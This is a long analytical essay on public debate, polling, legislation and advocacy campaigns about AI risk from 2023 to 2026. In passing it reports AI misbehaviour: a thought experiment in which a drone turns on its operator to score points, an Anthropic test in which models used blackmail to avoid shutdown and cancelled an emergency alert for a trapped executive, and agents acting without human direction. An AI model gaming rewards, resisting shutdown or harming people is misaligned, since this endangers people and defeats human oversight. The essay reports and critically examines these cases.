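The society published a summary of the talk on its website, and the story spread from there. On 1 June The Guardian (2023) reported that a drone had decided to "kill" its operator in a virtual test by the US military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduces a five-sentence tweet, shared hundreds of times, that mentioned a simulation only in the attached screenshot. In a fact-check for PolitiFact, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, Tuquero (2023) quotes an Instagram post that said the drone "had a mind of its own".

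An Air Force spokeswoman replied that the service had run no such simulation. On 2 June the society added a note saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton said that the Air Force had never run the experiment and didn't need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reported the denial, as did other outlets. Jalopnik, a motoring site that had repeated the original story, also reported it in *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. PolitiFact rated the original claim false.

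Journalists had better grounds for this story than for the one about Facebook's chatbots. A senior official had said "we were training it", and a learned society had published his account. But a call to the Air Force might have stopped the story, and the BBC found several experts who had doubted it from the start. The correction rests on the word of Hamilton and his employer, and Full Fact noted that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run. Still, the only known source withdrew his account, and no evidence of a test has emerged. Presenting the test as real was misinformation, though the thought experiment illustrates a real problem, since programs do sometimes collect points in ways their designers never intended.

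### The first polls

That summer the AI Policy Institute, a new American think tank, commissioned YouGov to poll 1,001 voters between 18 and 21 July. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 72 per cent wanted to slow the development of AI and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Eighty-two per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 86 per cent believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought it could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Axios noted that the institute "favors a cautious approach" to deploying AI. People also tend to say yes when asked what AI *could* do, because even those who think a disaster very unlikely can call it possible.

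The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard the minds and welfare of AI systems, got similar answers when it surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers repeated a YouGov question that gave the arguments for the six-month pause, and 69 per cent supported it, the same share as in YouGov's own poll. Support for the pause was still 66 per cent when the question presented the matter as its critics saw it.

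The choice of answers affected the results more. When asked about the pace of AI development, 49 per cent said it was too fast, 30 per cent said it was fine, 19 per cent were unsure and under 3 per cent said it was too slow. Yet 71 per cent agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". Some people apparently favoured slowing AI down without thinking it was going too fast. People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, so 49 per cent is probably the safer estimate of how many were dissatisfied with the pace.

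Anthis and colleagues had asked a different sample some of the same questions in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. In that survey, 51 per cent thought that AI might harm them personally, compared with 59 per cent in spring 2023. Much of the worry therefore predated the letters and headlines, though they may have added to it.

All these questions measured concern rather than salience, and in the 2024 presidential campaign the candidates hardly discussed AI.

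### Bletchley

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The declaration was not binding, but the summit led to some new institutions. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced models, and leading companies agreed to let governments test some of them before release. The participants also asked Bengio to lead a review of the scientific evidence, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government about safety tests on their largest models. His successor, Donald Trump, cancelled it in January 2025.

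The guests at Bletchley were ministers, officials, executives, and selected researchers and campaigners. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in a letter to Sunak that he had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Harris made a related point in London on the opening day, asking whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his health plan. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable. As at Bletchley, the public had no formal part in the decision.

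### California's SB 1047

California came closest to passing a binding law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The bill aimed to prevent mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue developers who broke the rules.

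The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did the senior Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The companies did not share a single view of regulation. Altman had asked the Senate to require licences in 2023, but a year later OpenAI opposed this milder bill, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level.

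Some opponents falsely claimed that the bill would send start-up founders to prison if someone misused their models. An early version made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's safety, but it did not make failing to foresee misuse a crime. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August.

Polls also became part of the fight over SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute found large majorities for the bill. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against, after telling people that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying state bureaucrats. Few voters can have known much about the bill, so they probably relied mostly on the description in the question.

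Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He signed 17 narrower AI bills at about the same time.

### Which risks the news covered

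Most reporting on AI's harms was not about extinction, though the most famous headlines of 2023 were. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language news articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. The language model GPT-4o picked out and summarised those that described a harm, which left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. The researchers classified 1,060 of the summaries by hand and had GPT-4o classify the rest.

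Of the articles, 50.6 per cent reported societal risks, chiefly economic damage and political deception, and 32.9 per cent reported legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent and environmental risks in 1.9 per cent. Existential risk appeared most often in Europe and the Middle East (9 per cent) and least often in Africa. Outlets on the political right mentioned it more often than those on the left (9.1 per cent compared with 6.8 per cent), but mentioned environmental risks less often.

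These figures are rough. GPT-4o put about 15 per cent of the hand-checked summaries into a plainly wrong category, and Allaham and colleagues reported only the six of twelve categories that it classified most accurately. The sample has nothing from Latin America and no paywalled articles.

Allaham and colleagues' study of six countries covers the same period and draws on the same news database. It uses seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. GPT-4o's choices matched the human ones much better this time. For four of the seven categories, the table gives the percentage of each country's articles that reported that kind of risk, out of 12,385 articles in all.

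| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

In the United States, right-wing outlets wrote most about malicious use (43 per cent of their articles, against 36 per cent on the left). They covered socioeconomic and environmental harm less often than left-wing outlets did (26 per cent against 37), and discrimination and toxic content more often (36 per cent against 25). On discrimination and toxic content, right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against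 conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. In stories about unsafe AI systems, left-wing outlets tended to describe flimsy safeguards, while right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control.

### Who paid for the alarm

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied media coverage of technology for two decades, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the press missed the real story of 2023, which was that two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism, had financed and promoted the idea that AI will kill everyone. Rationalists are an online community, formed partly around Yudkowsky's writing, that tries to reason better. Effective altruists try to work out how money and careers can do the most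 good. Weiss-Blatt names the main funders as Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader later convicted of fraud. She says they funded hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. She adds that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, and that journalists rarely mentioned any of this when they quoted its warnings.

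The record supports much of this. The pause letter, the extinction statement and SB 1047 all had organisers with ties to this network, and its members have boasted of their influence. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, as writing that its ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

It is harder to show that the network drove the alarm. Weiss-Blatt herself offers another explanation, that frightening stories attract readers. A Guardian writer reported that his article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on best cases. This may also explain why she describes the media as "flooded" with doomsday scenarios when existential risk came up in only 7 per cent of the articles about harm, since a few widely read stories leave a stronger impression than thousands with few readers.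 Donors also did not create Hinton's reputation or the worries that half of Americans already reported in 2021.

Knowing every donor would not settle whether the warnings are true, because a charity may fund a scientist for what she already believes, and she may be right. Weiss-Blatt asks journalists to tell readers who is giving the warnings, which ideas shaped them and who pays, not to denounce them. That is a reasonable request, but she directs it at one side because, she says, optimists build things while "doomers" try to stop them. Industry pays for its own message too. Companies lobbied against SB 1047, and a business group commissioned the poll that showed voters against it. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*, and its readers would also want to know that his firm invests in AI.

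## Campaigns for a mass audience, and experiments on their messages, 2025 and 2026

By early 2025 the warnings of 2023 had led to little binding law in the United States. The people behind them had mostly tried to persuade those in power. Wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that the field never tried very hard to reach anyone else, and produced a great many papers but few clear explanations for lay readers.

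In 2025 some of the same organisations turned to the public with a book, a petition, marches, advertisements and paid videos. Campaigners soon disagreed about which risks to raise first. Many feared human extinction most, but the people they wanted to reach worried more about jobs and children. Several teams ran experiments to find out which subjects would move people to act.

### A book and a petition

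Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a New York Times bestseller. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Their argument resembles Bostrom's in *Superintelligence*, but they wrote for readers with no background in philosophy or computing.

Companies make a modern AI system by running a training program that adjusts billions of numbers until the output improves, and engineers can't tell from those numbers what the system will aim at. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a superintelligence made this way would have goals that nobody chose. They argue that it would pursue those goals at humanity's expense, for the reasons Bostrom gave, and that its makers would get no second chance. In the book, they therefore call for an international ban on building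 superintelligence.

Many critics accept that engineers can't choose a system's goals exactly but doubt that the goals would turn out so badly. Language models, for example, learn from human writing, which may make them better at interpreting what people want. Yudkowsky's side replies that a system can understand what people want without sharing those goals. Neither side can settle the point by experiment, since no superintelligence exists, and the argument doesn't justify the certainty of the title.

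In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that the technology would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. The pause letter had not required public support, and had left the writing of safety rules to laboratories and independent experts.

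The signatories came from camps that seldom agree. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, lists Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Prince Harry. This range makes it harder to dismiss the demand as one party's cause, but it doesn't show that the signatories share a reason. When Bannon, Beck, Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader later endorsed a joint declaration of AI policy priorities, The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that these allies did not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

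The institute describes its purpose as steering technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, but it chose gentler subjects for its advertising. In its $8 million American campaign of early 2026, Protect What's Human, it called for regulation to protect childhood and work. One film was about whether children would still grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and another praised the workers who built America. Combs adds that the campaign had the support of Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

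### Marches and members of parliament

Few people were willing to protest in person. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, also began a hunger strike, outside Google DeepMind in London. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) recounts that several outlets covered the strikes but the companies did not respond. Reichstadter had helped to found Stop AI, which practises civil disobedience. He had met his co-founder through PauseAI, an older group that does not allow such tactics.

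PauseAI, founded in 2023, campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI systems. A protest it held in London in summer 2025 drew a few dozen people. In late February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Organisers put the day's total at 500, including people at a discussion afterwards.

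The growth came partly from an alliance between PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new British group concerned with existing harms. They organised the march together, and the review *One year of PauseAI UK* says that they turned out in equal numbers. Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators who accused AI companies of taking their work, people worried about the water that data centres use, and a man with a master's degree in computational intelligence who mentioned Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment. The marchers the reporter asked had not followed that week's biggest AI story, a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the organisers had evidently reached people who do not read AI news every day.

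Three hundred marchers is still a small turnout. The post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology entrepreneur new to the field, compares it with the 1,800 people who signed a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town. Signing takes less effort than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in support. But protests against data centres, which became an issue in the American midterm elections, drew far larger numbers overall.

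ControlAI, a British non-profit, went to legislators directly. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports the group's claim that more than 100 members of the UK parliament, from several parties, support its call for stronger safeguards on advanced AI. The entrepreneur's post credits this support to a team of three who talked about catastrophe. A politician risks little by supporting a general call, and Britain still had no general AI law. But the case suggests that opening with extinction can work with a legislator who has time to ask questions, even if it fails with a hurried stranger.

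### Paid videos

The videos that ControlAI released on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One video that it paid an established creator to make had 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which reports these figures, also describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced creators, who had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

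In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety backed Team Human, a group of creators who asked their followers to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements. The centre said the creators had more than 300 million subscribers combined. That figure counts people more than once if they follow more than one of the channels, and many subscribers will not have watched the videos.

Sponsors who pay to reach an audience cannot count on the presenter agreeing with them. Hank Green, the presenter behind SciShow, told the newspaper that he wanted viewers to hear a variety of opinions, and that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

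Competition for viewers also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. The word had a basis in one deliberately contrived test, in which Anthropic's researchers gave models the chance to cancel an emergency alert for a trapped, fictional executive, and some did. But anyone who read only the title could take it for an account of a real crime. The story of the Air Force drone had misled people in a similar way.

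Both ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute speak openly about paying creators, but this helps viewers only if the video itself mentions the payment. The newspaper's account doesn't show how clearly each video did. Microsoft and Google have also hired social media stars to promote their chatbots. The US Federal Trade Commission expects anyone paid to recommend a product to tell the audience. But its guidance concerns commerce, and in 2023 the Federal Election Commission declined to make influencers disclose payment for political messages. A video for or against AI regulation can therefore be covered by neither agency's disclosure rules, whoever pays for it.

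### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 letters had objected that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the damage AI already does. This distraction argument depends on something being scarce, but its supporters do not always specify what. It could be an individual reader's capacity for worry, space in the news, charitable money or legislators' time.

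Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about individual readers. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to see news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or described its benefits. They then asked participants how they viewed a range of AI risks.

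The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more than existential risk did. Participants were randomly assigned what to read, so the headlines are the likely cause of the difference. Hoes and Gilardi had also registered their plans in advance, which limits the scope for picking convenient results afterwards. The results refute the argument that warnings about existential risk make individuals less concerned about present harms, at least in the short run.

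However, survey participants can worry about every risk at once, while editors have limited space and foundations have limited budgets, so they have to choose. Reading a few headlines in an experiment also differs from seeing years of coverage. There is only indirect evidence on whether existential risk displaces other subjects in the news. It was a small part of the coverage that Allaham and colleagues analysed, so it did not displace the other subjects, but nobody knows how many articles about discrimination editors would have run without it.

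The complaint about legislators has changed since 2023. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to opposing camps had polarised the field. She said politicians now see AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist, at a time when civil rights need more of their attention. Her claim is about politicians, so an experiment on newspaper readers cannot test it.

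In 2025 California's legislature passed both a law on companion chatbots, written with children in mind, and SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. This is a small piece of evidence against a strict trade-off between attention to present harms and attention to catastrophic risks. The trade-off may be stricter for funding, since a donor who gives a million dollars to research on extinction cannot give the same million to a civil rights group. But some of these donors might never have given it to the civil rights group.

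### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about his book, and his hosts polled the audience before and after. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including the argument that language models have an advantage because they learn from people. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

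The survey asked people how likely future AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, if companies went largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that the median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range. Using the midpoints, they summarise this as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent.

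The midpoints make the change look larger than it was, because a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle cross a boundary. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

How far people moved depended on how much they said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

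| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have changed their views most because they had the most to learn, or because they were the least able to spot a weak argument. The figures fit either explanation. The apparent reversal among experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make more of the objections Kestin raised, but they call the evidence tentative. The researchers also relied on people to say whether they were experts, and asked only after the talk.

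The audience was far from typical, since people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent of the matched group agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Researchers asked AI specialists a similar question about extinction in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, and the median answer was 5 per cent. The matched results exclude about half of the roughly 180 people at Harvard.

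Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, but they do not mention that the study had no control group. Polling people at an unrelated lecture, or at a talk by a critic of the book, could have shown how much answers shift when people answer the same question twice or spend an hour thinking about it. The claim that the event caused the rise is therefore plausible but unproved. Kestin and Soares also say that people who raised their estimates tended to grow more confident, and take this as a sign of genuine learning, but a rousing and mistaken speech could have the same effect.

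Both researchers were on stage, and Soares was assessing how persuasive his own case was. They disclose their roles in the paper and report the less favorable results, such as those involving the two experts. Still, no one has yet shown that the evening changed what anyone did, and someone with no stake in the book should repeat the test with a control group and ask the audience again a month later.

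### The case for leading with concrete harms

Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people will not mobilise around extinction, and propose three psychological barriers to explain why. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists that wants stronger protection against AI risks, including catastrophic ones.

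The first barrier they describe is that people avoid reminders of death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people defend their existing view of the world and reject the message. The second is exponential growth bias. People tend to expect steady change and underestimate anything that keeps doubling, so a scenario in which AI improves itself within months feels unrealistic. The third comes from the self-reference effect. People engage with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

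These are inferences from other fields, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit, and nobody had tested them on AI messages. The first is the weakest, because 21 laboratories failed to reproduce a classic result of terror management theory in *Many Labs 4* (2022). Jeffrey Ladish, who runs an AI safety research group, told his audience at the Berkeley fellowship that when he tells strangers in bars and taxis he thinks everyone might die, they usually want to hear more. His anecdotes are about curiosity, which may not lead people to act, for example by writing to a legislator.

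Nuclear war poses a problem for the third barrier because it too could kill nearly everyone, yet the 1983 television film *The Day After* moved public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the film's audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities. If they are right, the obstacle is a lack of examples, and a sufficiently alarming AI incident could remove it.

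For their own test, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and gave every participant 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the participant picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This format forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary scale they can rate everything highly. Among the themes, jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last.

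The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could sharply lower its average, as a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality did for the mental health theme. Participants were also predicting what would move them, which people often get wrong. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected that worry with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

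### Social Change Lab's trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In a trial published in March 2026, it gave 3,467 British adults randomly assigned arguments about AI's harms, drawn from a set of 11, and scored the arguments on an index of willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. In its own summary, in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the lab gives the same order and notes that jobs are the harm people mention most without prompting.

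Neither account explains which answers went into the index or how the lab weighted them. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the other scores against the highest one. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act on it, and a wide gap on the index could correspond to a narrow gap in behaviour. If each person read only one argument, roughly 300 people read each, so harms with similar scores might rank in a different order in a second trial.

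Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But this figure combines all the participants, so it does not show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction.

The lab's funding is also a reason for caution about the result. Its crowdfunding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent supporters. That fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI, and the article in Waging Nonviolence follows its account of the trial with a call for other donors to support such groups. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limited their room to steer the outcome, but the result would be more convincing if people with no connection to climate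 campaigning repeated the trial and found the same.

Trippenbach's team did not test an environmental message, so the two studies don't contradict each other about which message ranked first. They measured different things in different countries, and extinction ranked last in both. Both also suggest that worrying people about AI doesn't necessarily move them to act. Autonomous weapons were the subject most likely to make people regard AI as a threat, according to other Social Change Lab research that Transformer saw, but they were evidently not the subject most likely to move people to act.

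Anger may explain part of the difference. In the trial it was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. People have a company to be angry with and a council meeting to attend when a data centre is planned, but not when the concern is a future superintelligence. But the trial did not assign anger at random, so people already inclined to act may simply have been angrier. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes an analysis of 24,785 Change.org petitions in which outrage helped posts about them spread but did not always bring signatures.

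Frightening messages do have uses. In a climate study of more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, summarised by the website Resilience, a message of doom was the most effective at getting people to share information on social media. Some people also act on warnings of extinction. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition for federal safety laws, had 29,455 signatures by late October 2026, after extinction risk had become front-page news. There was no matching petition about jobs or children, so nobody can tell whether opening with a different concern would have drawn more signatures.

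### Support for which policies?

The main objection to leading with concrete harms, if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, is that a campaign can succeed without affecting the training of more powerful models. For example, parents might write to their representatives about chatbots and suicide, and the legislature might respond by setting a minimum age. Trippenbach and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They warn that such campaigns may stall at age limits, parental controls or symbolic bans, which calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity. Halting a data centre has a similar limit, since the company can often build it elsewhere.

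Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should attach broader remedies to the narrow complaint. After a death linked to a chatbot, campaigners can demand safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Those measures would apply to the next chatbot and could also apply to a system that might help someone make a weapon. As an analogy rather than a forecast, Trippenbach and colleagues note that air quality, wildlife and energy also looked like separate problems until campaigners combined them as "the environment".

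*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds a British precedent. Molly Russell died at 14, and a coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to her death. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which ministers keep extending. The post proposes that the public make an issue impossible to ignore and that experts draft the law. But politicians choose between drafts, and they may well prefer an easy measure that satisfies angry voters. The entrepreneur concedes that the step from narrow harms to control of the most advanced AI is the least proven part of the argument.

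The most direct evidence on that step comes from Engagious, an American opinion research firm. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. The script started with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moved on to catastrophe and ended with six policies. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, an emergency off switch and a greater say for citizens over data centres.

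People supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That weakens the objection, because people who fear extinction also want testing and incident reports, and it suggests that campaigners can ask for those measures without first convincing people that AI could cause extinction. But the script supplied the policies, so participants did not arrive at them from their worries about jobs. A campaign that names no policy may get whatever the legislature finds easiest. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

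In July, the part of the script about catastrophe relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, much as the 2023 statement had relied on eminent signatories. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer seemed far-fetched to them. Several brought up *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* unprompted.

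This is what one would expect if extinction had lacked an example, as the comparison with *The Day After* implied. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because the firm reports no scores and changed other parts of the script between the rounds. One was an argument that AI makes people stupid, which had failed because users didn't think it applied to them. The August script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result. The firm also tested an optimistic script and found its arguments weak, but people who work for the industry might have written a better one.

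Engagious describes tapping into present worries and then using the credibility gained to introduce catastrophic risks. This order of topics works in a focus group, but it raises a question of candour. A campaigner who believes in both concerns, and says so, can honestly start with the one that listeners already recognise. The approach becomes misleading when people sign up to protect their water supply and later find their names on a call to prevent extinction. Some would object strongly. One reader who commented on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thinks that the arguments about extinction risk are wrong and that they help AI companies with their marketing. This reader would refuse to join a movement devoted only to extinction risk but would join one about harms that are already visible.

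By November 2026 some groups were combining warnings about different harms. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that four advocacy organisations asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing new models. Their complaint cites recent incidents in which AI agents acted without human direction, as well as executives' own warnings about the death of everyone on the planet. The head of one of the groups spoke instead about chatbots that had pushed children toward suicide.

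## Attempts to give the public a say, and the case for them

Organisers of deliberative forums ask people with no agreed demand what companies or governments should do, whereas campaigners usually decide what they want before they approach the public. Polls can't easily replace these forums, because they give only a broad idea of how people might judge different rules (Frazier, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, 2026). Such forums, and simpler ways of asking the public, have multiplied since 2023. Connected by Data (2026), a British organisation that promotes public participation in decisions about data and AI, has published a casebook of more than 80 examples. Several arguments support these efforts, and each depends on different premises and faces a different objection.

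### Consent

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without permission, even if the operation would help. The argument from consent applies the same principle to AI. It assumes that nobody may impose serious risks on others without their agreement, that AI companies are doing so, and that neither buying a product nor voting every few years counts as agreement. Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. In the summary published by the Social Science Research Council, they warn that AI and the rules for it will lack legitimacy, and may provoke a backlash, unless the people affected help to shape them.

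Eight billion people can't each have a veto over a technology, though, and a thousand volunteers can't accept a risk for everyone else. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes collective consent for one part of the problem, the use of personal data, with an assembly chosen by lot deciding for the community. People outside the assembly might accept its decision, as they accept a jury's, because the procedure was fair and they could have been chosen themselves.

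The most damaging objection is that those in power can consult the public and then do as they please. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, made this point about city planning in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), where she classed consultation as a form of tokenism. *Lost in Translation* (2025) similarly argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI.

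Supporters can reply that some exercises transfer power and others don't, so each should be judged separately. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework, the Democracy Levels, for assessing how far an organisation uses democratic processes to make its decisions and how good those processes are. But supporters who judge exercises this way have to concede that a company that remains free to ignore the outcome can't claim to have the public's consent, though it may still learn something from the exercise.

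### Knowledge

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Government scientists told sheep farmers the problem would pass within weeks. They had assumed the soil would hold the caesium, as clay does, but the peaty soil of the hills kept releasing it into the grass. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist who interviewed the farmers, described other mistakes in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test a treatment for the ground, although farmers warned that animals used to the open fells would lose condition in a pen. The scientists later abandoned the experiment. Wynne used the case to argue against the common view that people distrust experts because they know too little science. These farmers had watched experts make confident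 predictions that failed, and ignore people who knew the land.

One argument for consulting the public is that people who live or work with a technology know things that its developers don't, and the developers won't find out unless they ask. A nurse, for instance, may know that her colleagues dismiss a program's warnings unread because there are so many of them. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy at Harvard, argues in *Technologies of Humility* (2003) that experts' methods of predicting risk tend to leave out whatever they can't measure. She wants citizens to help with questions that calculation doesn't settle, such as how to define the problem, who is most vulnerable and who gains or loses.

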